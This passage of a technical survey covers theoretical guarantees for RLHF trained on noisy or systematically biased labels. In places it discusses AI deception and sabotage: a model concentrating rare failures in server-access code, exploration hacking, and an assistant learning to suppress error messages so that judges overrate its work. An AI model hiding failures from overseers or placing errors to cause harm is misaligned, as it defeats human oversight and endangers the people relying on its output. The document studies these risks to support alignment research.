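Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound a quantity of this kind for the trained policy, as a guarantee should, though their $J$ also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. But they assume that training has access to the true reward of every response, so their theorem leaves out label error and does not estimate how much weak labels worsen the policy.

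### 6. It separates average-case from worst-case errors

Guarantees in learning theory usually cover a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, for some small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a coding model that attempts a million tasks could still fail on about 1,000 of them. If those failures are isolated and unrelated, ordinary testing and repair may be enough to handle them.

UK AISI argues that the same success rate is much less reassuring for a very capable model. Standard theory treats the failures as randomly distributed over the data, but in the worst case for safety the model can choose where they fall. A model trying to cause harm could do 999,000 tasks perfectly and put its 1,000 failures into the code that controls access to a company's servers. The theorem would still hold, because it limits only the number of failures. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* similarly says that average-case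 arguments give little assurance if an outside attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states.

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every error has the worst possible outcome. They then ask how many bad actions would cause unacceptable harm, and whether the model could fit that many into a single run before the system resets. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An average run then contains only one bad action, but over 1,000 runs the same average would allow a model to take all 1,000 bad actions in one run and none in the rest. Their argument therefore also requires the runs to be isolated, so that the model can't coordinate its errors across them.

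Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, gives the case for average-case bounds in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. A developer can then keep retraining the model on the decisions that actually come up, and the model's mistakes cost little before training corrects them. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, before the model can learn from new data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most

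$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". With 100 times as many decisions, this bound grows only 10-fold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The proof works for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural network losses are not convex, and for them Christiano offers only an informal argument that a similar result should hold.

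The proof also assumes a perfect training objective, which weak labels do not provide. Buhl and colleagues suggest a version for a model that still errs in a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases after training:

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T).$$

The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With $k = 1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, it overtakes the other term after 10,000 decisions. From then on, retraining does little to reduce the average loss, which stays near $0.01\rho$ per decision.

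This may be acceptable for a model that suggests the next line of code to a programmer who reads it, because $\rho$ is tiny, but it is not acceptable where a single answer can do irreversible damage. An average-case guarantee is therefore enough if the developer can show that single errors do little harm and that the model can't combine them into serious harm. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes setting, the world can deteriorate through many small steps, none of which people understand.

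A worst-case guarantee can also be empty, since a model that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer. The debate protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on a stability condition, which requires that an argument's validity not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its individual claims. The protocol needs this condition to be useful but not to be safe, because it returns no answer where the condition fails, according to Buhl and colleagues. If the condition failed on most questions, the protocol would be safe but of little use.

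### 7. Ordinary training reaches the promised solution with a finite number of labels

Proofs about debate often concern an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. UK AISI notes that the safety guarantees hold only if training converges closely enough to the equilibrium. Training may instead settle on a worse solution. A model may also avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of a reliable way to rule this out a major gap in their safety case.

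*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of training that never finds a winning strategy. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. A proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments, and an opponent replies. One argument always leads the judge to the correct answer, and the other leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the opponent gives. The proposer keeps its choice until it loses a round, then tries another.

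With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the opponent then repeats the proposer's answer, the proposer wins every round and never discovers its mistake, even though an unbeatable strategy with the correct answer was available throughout. If the opponent instead contradicts the proposer every time, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

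Lechner and colleagues also study judges who sometimes give the wrong verdict. For some problems, a learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, $k$ wrong labels lead to about $k$ mistakes plus a smaller term. A guarantee therefore can't assume that a 1% error rate in the labels leads to a 1% error rate in the model, although these problems are artificial and involve debate, so they don't show that RLHF multiplies errors this way.

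A guarantee would also have to state how many labels the procedure needs. A consistent estimator might have an error of $1/\ln n$ after $n$ labels, which shrinks to zero but needs about 485 million labels to reach 5% and more than $10^{43}$ to reach 1%. Consistent procedures can also be impractical for other reasons. Somerstep and colleagues describe theirs as idealised and possibly unsuitable for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

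Li and colleagues provide rates for the training itself. With $n$ prompts and $T$ steps of gradient ascent, their bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps, and halving the second takes four times as many prompts. For stochastic gradient ascent, which estimates each step from a sample of the data, the first term becomes $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. Both rates assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response, but training a language model normally changes its internal features.

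## Random labelling errors and what they cost

The simplest kind of label error is a slip that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose a judge prefers the first of two responses with probability $p$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but then clicks the wrong button with probability $\rho$. The slips are independent and equally likely on every comparison. The first response wins the label if the judge prefers it and doesn't slip, or prefers the other and does, so its observed win rate is

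$$\tilde p = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p) = (1-2\rho)\,p + \rho.$$

Christiano and colleagues (2017) assume that people answer at random on 10% of comparisons. This is the same model with $\rho = 0.05$, because half of the random answers match the judge's preference by chance.

With $\rho = 0.2$, a response that judges prefer 80% of the time wins 68% of the labels, and one that they prefer 95% of the time wins 77%. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)(p - \tfrac12)$. When $\rho$ is below one half, the response that judges prefer still wins most of the labels, so enough labels on the same pair will identify it, but at $\rho = 0.5$ each response is equally likely to win a label, whichever one judges prefer.

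### Uneven shrinkage

The order survives, but the distances between rewards do not. This is what a Bradley–Terry model fits when $\rho = 0.2$, even with unlimited labels:

| True preference rate | True reward gap | Observed rate | Fitted reward gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 41% |
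| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and this matters because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response. If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by reducing the KL weight $\beta$ by that factor.

A toy reward model gives points for a correct calculation and for each source cited. Each training pair differs either in the calculation or by one source, but not both. With clean labels, the model would learn that a correct calculation is worth 2.94 points and each source 1.39. A response with a correct calculation and no sources would then score higher than one with a wrong calculation and two sources, 2.94 to 2.77. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the model learns values of 1.21 and 0.75, and the response with the wrong calculation scores higher, 1.51 to 1.21. If the reference model gives the two responses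 equally often, the optimal policy for this learned reward at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the wrong one about 20 times as often as the right one.

Labels on that exact pair would still have favoured the correct calculation, by about 53% to 47%. The errors average out on each pair, but the reward model had to extrapolate to a pair it hadn't seen. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) cites a more general proof by Long and Servedio that any method based on a convex potential is ill-suited to random label noise. The logistic loss used in reward modelling is a convex potential.

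### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows $\rho$ can repair the damage by changing the loss. Natarajan and colleagues worked out the correction for yes-or-no classification, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to DPO and to reward models. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response labelled as the winner minus the score of the other, and let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the ordinary loss on one pair. The corrected loss is

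$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(\Delta) - \rho\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Here $\ell(-\Delta)$ is the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. Suppose the model scores the judge's real choice 2 points above the alternative, so the loss on a clean label is 0.13. With $\rho = 0.2$, the corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it was flipped. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$, the same as the clean loss. The two always match on average, so training can target the clean loss without identifying which labels are wrong.

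Label smoothing, a common heuristic, also mixes the two losses, but it adds the second term where the correction subtracts it. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it further shrinks the gaps that label noise has already shrunk. In the example above, smoothing with $\rho = 0.2$ would turn the observed 68% into 61%, further from the true 80%.

Since $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, the corrected loss simplifies to

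$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,\Delta.$$

The correction is therefore a bonus for widening the gap in the direction of the label. When the data contain many labels on similar pairs, some labels point each way, so their bonuses partly cancel, and what remains stretches the gap back to its true size. But if each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to memorise them all, the loss falls without limit as the gaps grow, whether or not the labels are right. One label per pair is common, and language models are very flexible. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original is positive, and *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links negative average losses to overfitting in several kinds of weakly supervised learning. The usual remedies are biased losses or a floor that stops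 the average from going negative, but with either one the loss no longer exactly matches the clean loss.

Another option is to build the flips into the likelihood and minimise $-\log\big[(1-\rho)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \rho\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$, which is in effect what Christiano and colleagues did. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this is a biased estimate of the clean loss, but with enough data and a correct model, minimising it still recovers the true gaps, because those gaps make the noisy labels most likely. The loss is also bounded below.

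### The price in labels

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on regret for DPO with the corrected loss. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the score that determines each response's probability is a linear function of $d$ fixed features. For a language model this amounts to training only the last layer. If the labelled responses cover all the features, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Regret} \le O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\rho)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

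where $n$ is the number of labels and $\kappa$ is larger when the reference model covers the features poorly. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of reward gaps that the policies allow. Four times as many labels halve the bound. To get the same bound as with clean labels, a developer needs $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many:

| Flip rate $\rho$ | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
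|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |

Moderate random error is therefore easy to overcome. Natarajan and colleagues had found a similar dependence for classification, where the corresponding factor is $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$ and $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the flip rates for positive and negative examples.

The bound is less useful for deciding how many labels to buy. The required number grows with $1/\gamma^2$, and if the policies allow reward gaps of up to 5, $\gamma$ is about 1/150 and $1/\gamma^2$ is over 22,000. The result is also weaker for neural networks whose features change during training. The bound on the parameter error then has an extra term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, so it no longer shows that training converges to the right policy.

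The method did better in experiments than these constants suggest. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a reward model and then used PPO, the scores were 0.78 without correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 on clean labels. These tests suit the method because the researchers flipped the labels at random and knew the rate.

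### Estimating the flip rate

A developer with human labels does not know the error rate and can't infer it from win rates alone. An observed win rate of 68% could mean that judges prefer the response 80% of the time and mislabel 20% of comparisons, or that they prefer it 68% of the time and never mislabel. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates the bottleneck in applying loss corrections, and reports that earlier work estimated them using clean labels, repeated noisy labels or additional assumptions.

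Suppose 400 comparisons are so clear that a careful judge would never choose the worse response. If 80 of their labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.2, give or take 0.04.

**Repeated labels.** If judges mislabel independently at rate $\rho$, two of them agree with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\rho)^2$. The 73% agreement typical of early RLHF projects would then mean that $\rho$ is at most 0.16. The true error rate could be much lower, because judges also disagree when two responses are about equally good.

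*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) shows that the flip rate can't exceed the smallest share of minority labels on any input, and uses that share as the estimate. For preferences, if even the most one-sided pair has 8% of labels disagreeing with the majority, $\rho$ is at most 0.08. It equals 0.08 only if error-free judges would have been unanimous on that pair. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) first estimates the flip probabilities from noisy data, then trains with a corrected loss.

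People probably mislabel obvious pairs less often than difficult ones, so error rates estimated from obvious pairs may be too low for the rest. One way to allow for unequal reliability is to weight each pair by the labeller's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) do this with several losses, including the corrected one, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

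In practice, researchers often try several values of $\rho$ and keep the one that works best. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. That is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong.

Overestimating the error rate $\rho$ is more dangerous than underestimating it. The response that wins 77% of labels when $\rho$ is 0.2 has a true gap of 2.94. An estimate of 0.1 gives a corrected gap of 1.64, which is too small but better than the uncorrected 1.21. An estimate of 0.22 gives 4.0, and an estimate of 0.23 gives an infinite gap.

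### Feedback from several imperfect sources

Preference labels often come from a mixture of contractors, experts and automated graders, and their errors need not be independent flips at a constant rate. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow almost any pattern of error but limit the total. Training runs for $K$ rounds. In each round the current policy produces an output, a fixed reference policy produces another, and $M$ sources each say which is better. If an ideal judge would prefer the policy's output with probability $p_k$ in round $k$, and source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$, then every source must satisfy

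$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k| \le \omega.$$

After each round, the algorithm refits its model of the comparisons, giving less weight to those on which the reward models that still fit the data disagree most. A biased label on one of these unusual comparisons could otherwise distort the whole model. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest sum of predicted win rate against the reference and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus makes it explore outputs that might be good. The algorithm also learns how the environment responds to actions, and keeps a weighted sample of past data to make the analysis manageable.

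Regret here is the total shortfall in win rate over all rounds, as an ideal judge would measure it. When the effect of each action is known in advance, as when a language model adds a word to its response, and the reward is linear in $d$ features, Shi and colleagues prove a bound of

$$\tilde O\big(d\sqrt{K/M} + d\,\omega\big),$$

where the tilde means that the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds, going from 4 sources to 16 cuts $\sqrt{K/M}$ from 50 to 25. If $\omega$ is 200, this hardly matters, because the second term is much larger and extra sources don't reduce it. No algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case, since Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$.

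Regret can be far higher when an algorithm ignores the imperfection in the labels. Shi and colleagues show that it can grow like $\omega\sqrt{K}$ for an algorithm that also explores optimistically, but pools all labels with equal weight and treats them as if they came from the ideal judge. With $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, one source and $\omega = 10$, this gives a regret of 1,000, compared with about 110 for the weighted algorithm, ignoring constants. The pooled algorithm settles on a biased reward estimate and keeps choosing outputs whose reward it overestimates. Adding sources reduces the random variation but not a bias that all of them share.

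This bound is little help against a constant flip rate, however. When $\rho = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$, each label's probability is off by 0.12, which adds up to 1,200 over 10,000 rounds. This total grows in proportion to $K$, so the bound on regret per round never falls to zero. Shi and colleagues' guarantee is useful when errors are rare or fade over time, while the corrected loss handles persistent errors that are random and have a known rate. A developer must also choose an upper limit for $\omega$ in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true total exceeds it.

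### Verifiers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can often take the judge's place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study verifiers that accept wrong answers at a rate $\rho_{\mathrm{FP}}$ and reject correct ones at a rate $\rho_{\mathrm{FN}}$. Their "backward" correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

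$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_{\mathrm{FP}}}{1 - \rho_{\mathrm{FP}} - \rho_{\mathrm{FN}}}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0.

These errors do less harm than flipped preferences. The average uncorrected reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so every difference in reward shrinks by the same factor of 0.7. This gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward, but the order of the answers can't reverse as it did in the toy reward model.

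Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_{\mathrm{FN}}$. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by $\rho_{\mathrm{FN}}$ and from each rejected answer by $\rho_{\mathrm{FN}} - 1$. They prove that the average update then points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. These multipliers differ from the raw rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, which doesn't change the average update, so the same is true without any correction. Any advantage must therefore come from details of practical training that the theorem leaves out, such as small batches and limits on the size of each update. But the popular algorithm GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question, which cancels both corrections almost exactly, so Cai and colleagues had to bypass that step.

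One method estimates the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random 10% of rejected answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the language model overturns 7 of the 70 rejections it reviews. That suggests the verifier wrongly rejected about 70 of roughly 370 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 19%. The estimate relies on the language model being right and on the verifier accepting almost no wrong answers.

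Across four models trained with a real rule-based verifier, combining the forward correction with these second opinions raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected training. Second opinions without the correction did worse than the uncorrected verifier on three of the four models, so the correction contributed to the gain.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format, with false-negative rates of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training reduced a small model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't cover format-dependent errors. If the verifier's errors depend on a feature of the answer that the policy can control, such as its style, no constant correction can remove all of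 the bias.

### How far the guarantees go

Of the results here, Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem meets the most requirements from the checklist. Its target is the reward behind the judges' error-free choices, and it bounds regret for a finite number of labels. A developer can partly check its assumption about label error on comparisons with known answers. But the theorem also assumes coverage, fixed features and training that finds the minimum of the loss. Shi and colleagues also bound regret, and their algorithm gathers its own comparisons as it explores, so it doesn't depend on an existing dataset with good coverage. Their limit on total error is harder to check because it refers to an ideal judge whom nobody can consult. Cai and colleagues prove only that the average reward or update is right, and they don't bound regret. None of the three results separates scattered failures from a few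 catastrophic ones.

A student model trained on randomly flipped labels can be more accurate than those labels, but so can a majority vote over enough labels. The proofs don't use anything the student learned in pretraining. At best, they guarantee that the student matches the model the same judges would have produced without random errors, and that model would still reflect the judges' systematic errors.

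## Systematic labelling errors that more data cannot remove

Collecting more labels averages out judges' random errors, but not a mistake that judges make every time. If people trust programs with thorough comments and can't spot a security flaw, a thousand of them will prefer the well-commented program just as ten would, whether or not it is safe to run.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that on a share $\alpha = 0.1$ of prompts, the user wants a program whose security the judges can't assess. The model can write program A, which has thorough comments, or program B, which has none. One program is secure and has reward 1, and the other has a security flaw and has reward 0, so the gap is $\Delta = 1$. A is secure in one possible world and B in the other, and the rewards on all other prompts are the same in both worlds.

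1. The judges can't see the flaw, so their labels have the same probabilities in both worlds. For example, A might win 80% of the comparisons whether or not it is secure.
2. A training algorithm turns labels into a policy. It may use randomness and may choose which pairs to ask about, but it receives the same kind of data in both worlds, so it produces the same policies with the same probabilities.
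3. Let $q$ be the average probability that the trained policy writes A on one of the hard prompts. By the previous step, $q$ is the same in both worlds.
4. If A is secure, the policy loses $\alpha\Delta(1-q)$ on the hard prompts. If B is secure, it loses $\alpha\Delta q$.
5. These two losses add up to $\alpha\Delta$ for every $q$, so the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\max\{\alpha\Delta(1-q),\; \alpha\Delta q\} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\Delta}{2} = 0.05.$$

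The number of labels appears nowhere in this argument, so the bound is the same for ten labels and ten billion.

Ordinary RLHF with a small KL penalty follows the judges, so $q$ is close to 1. It loses almost nothing if A is secure and about 0.1 if A is flawed. A policy that picks at random loses 0.05 either way. Developers can still have good reason to follow their judges. If there is only a 5% chance that the judges are wrong about these programs, following them loses 0.005 on average, compared with 0.05 for picking at random, but developers must estimate that chance from something other than the labels.

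The bound also assumes that the model must write one of the two programs. If it could pass the job to a security specialist, and doing so were worth 0.8 in both worlds, it would lose only 0.02. UK AISI includes abstention of this kind in its research agenda, but points out that abstaining removes the model's responses to difficult inputs from training.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose the user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time then seem to this user to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, whose options really succeed 60% and 80% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Someone who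 sees only the choices can therefore do no better than guess whether the user is biased.

This bias does limited harm because the better response still looks better. The loss of 0.05 requires a bias that changes which response labellers prefer, such as a preference for comments regardless of security.

Two reward functions can also fit the same labels when the judges are right. If the correct answer is the longer one in every labelled pair, a reward for correctness and a reward for length explain the data equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, and that confounded features like these can fit the observed rankings while distorting the reward values that determine the policy. This ambiguity is easier to remove than the error in the security flaw example, because competent judges could compare a short correct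 answer with a long wrong one. In the security flaw example, new pairs don't help as long as the same judges label them.

### What it helps to know which prompts are hard

Judges are rarely quite as uninformative as in the two-worlds argument. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies labels that carry a faint signal on the hard prompts and none on the rest. Suppose A wins a share $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of labels on the hard prompts if it is better, and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ if B is better. After $n$ prompts, every algorithm has an expected regret, in at least one of the worlds, of at least

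$$\frac{\alpha\Delta}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha k}, \qquad k = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

$k$ measures how much evidence one label on a hard prompt gives about which world is real, and it is about $8\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.025 before any labels arrive, 0.011 after 100 prompts and less than 0.00001 after 1,000. Gaikwad calls the theorem an impossibility result, but the bound approaches zero as data accumulate, so the theorem only sets a minimum on how much data is needed.

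The matching upper bound uses a *calibration oracle*, a hypothetical tool that says which prompts are hard. The developer buys labels only on those prompts and takes the majority verdict. To bring expected regret down to $\eta$, this requires about

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\alpha\Delta}{\eta}$$

labels. With the same numbers and a target of $\eta = 0.001$, that is 230 labels, and the developer has to look through about 2,300 prompts to find enough hard ones. The lower bound implies that no method could reach this target with fewer than about 400 prompts, so the two results agree to within a factor of six.

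However, as Gaikwad states the assumption, labels favour the truly better response with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. This is a problem if A is better in the first world and B in the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A wins 60% of labels in the first world. In the second, B wins 40%, so A wins 60% again. The labels are then identical, and regret can't be pushed below 0.05 even with a perfect oracle, because knowing where the judges are unreliable doesn't reveal which response is better. The proof of the upper bound works only if the labels lean towards the truth in both worlds, or at least differ between them in a known way.

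The 230 labels are also enough only because the two worlds differ in one yes-or-no fact that settles every hard prompt. If there were 50 kinds of hard prompt and the judges could be right about some and wrong about others, each kind would need its own labels.

Nobody has a perfect oracle, and Gaikwad calculates that using an oracle that finds only half of the hard prompts doubles the number of prompts needed. One proposed substitute is to train two preference models on different data and flag the prompts on which they disagree. This could find prompts with noisy labels, but it would probably miss the security flaw, because both models would learn the same preference for comments.

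### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some judges would recognise a bad result but never see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in that case. (This is Leon Lang, not the Lang who wrote about the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation.) Let $s$ be everything that happened while the model worked on a task, and $G(s)$ its true value. The judge sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what probably happened. The judge then compares two observations by their expected values under this belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry randomness. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited labels RLHF learns the value

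$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

which is how good the events look to the judge. The policy is then optimal for appearances. Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one.

- In **deceptive inflation**, the policy makes the judge overestimate its results by more on average, and looks better than the reference policy.
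- In **overjustification**, the policy makes the judge underestimate its results by less on average, but its true results are worse.

If RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. This is because a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The preferred policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal policy but a lower true value, so the estimation errors must account for the difference.

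In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant suppressed the error message. When the log shows only the driver installation, the judge can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

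Suppose that CUDA installs half the time and that the judge, on seeing a log like this, thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The judge then values the log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$. Hiding errors produces a visible success half the time and this ambiguous log otherwise, so the judge values it on average at $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$. The table also gives the values when CUDA has a 10% chance of installing and the judge thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

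| What the assistant does | True value, 50% case | Apparent value, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Apparent value, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious judge would prevent this, since hiding errors is no longer advantageous once the judge thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. But in the 10% case, suspicion causes overjustification. The assistant attempts a hopeless installation when it should stop after the drivers, because the judge prefers a logged failure to a log that might conceal one.

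The problem occurs outside toy examples. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The judges watched on video and sometimes rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

A developer who knows exactly what the judge saw and believed could only partly correct for it. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The judge's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 10 for both fits the labels perfectly, and so does a reward of 30 for success with suppressed errors and −10 for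 success without. Under the second reward, hiding errors is worth 13 points and logging them is worth −6.5, so the assistant would again learn to hide them.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly which rewards are consistent with the labels. Two rewards fit the same labels if, up to a constant, their difference averages to zero under the judge's belief for every observation. When such rewards can differ only by a constant, the labels determine the right policy, and a small error in modelling the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned reward. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, they also tested a version that accounts for the judge's viewpoint. It chose the right policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the labels did not determine the right policy.

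### What judges believe about the model

A judge who sees everything can also give a harmful label if they are wrong about what the model will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A judge who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car is clumsy, it learns to take the cliff road and eventually drives off the cliff.

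The theory changes the Bradley–Terry model so that the judge compares actions by how well things would go if the model being trained then behaved as the judge expects. The judge's ideal belief about that behaviour is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can reach with the given comparisons. If the model has limits that training can't remove, expecting it to behave perfectly may not be ideal.

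Suppose a judge's estimate of one action's value in one situation differs by $\delta$ from the estimate under the ideal belief. Then

$$J(\text{trained policy}) \;\ge\; J(\text{best reachable policy}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. An error of 0.5 costs at most 5 points when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The proof assumes that judges compare single actions without random error, and that the policy follows every preference and stores a separate choice for each situation. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so one mistaken belief could change its behaviour on many of them. Developers also can't calculate $\delta$, since they would need to know the best policy that training could reach.

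In a simulated grid with cliffs, labels were usually more useful when the judge had accurate beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a judge who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a judge who assumed no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels from the judge who assumed no random moves led to a higher average return, 3.1 compared with 1.5 for the judge with the correct belief.

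The human study tested whether such beliefs affect real labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The researchers analysed 46 participants per group who had passed attention checks, and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect). Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video.

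So a single video can shift labels on the same clips. If every judge has seen the same unrepresentative demonstration, hiring more judges won't remove the bias it caused. An easy remedy is to show judges a representative sample of the current model's behavior before they start, and to update the sample as training continues. The study didn't train a policy on its participants' labels, so we don't know how much this would improve the trained policy.

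### Making the worlds distinguishable

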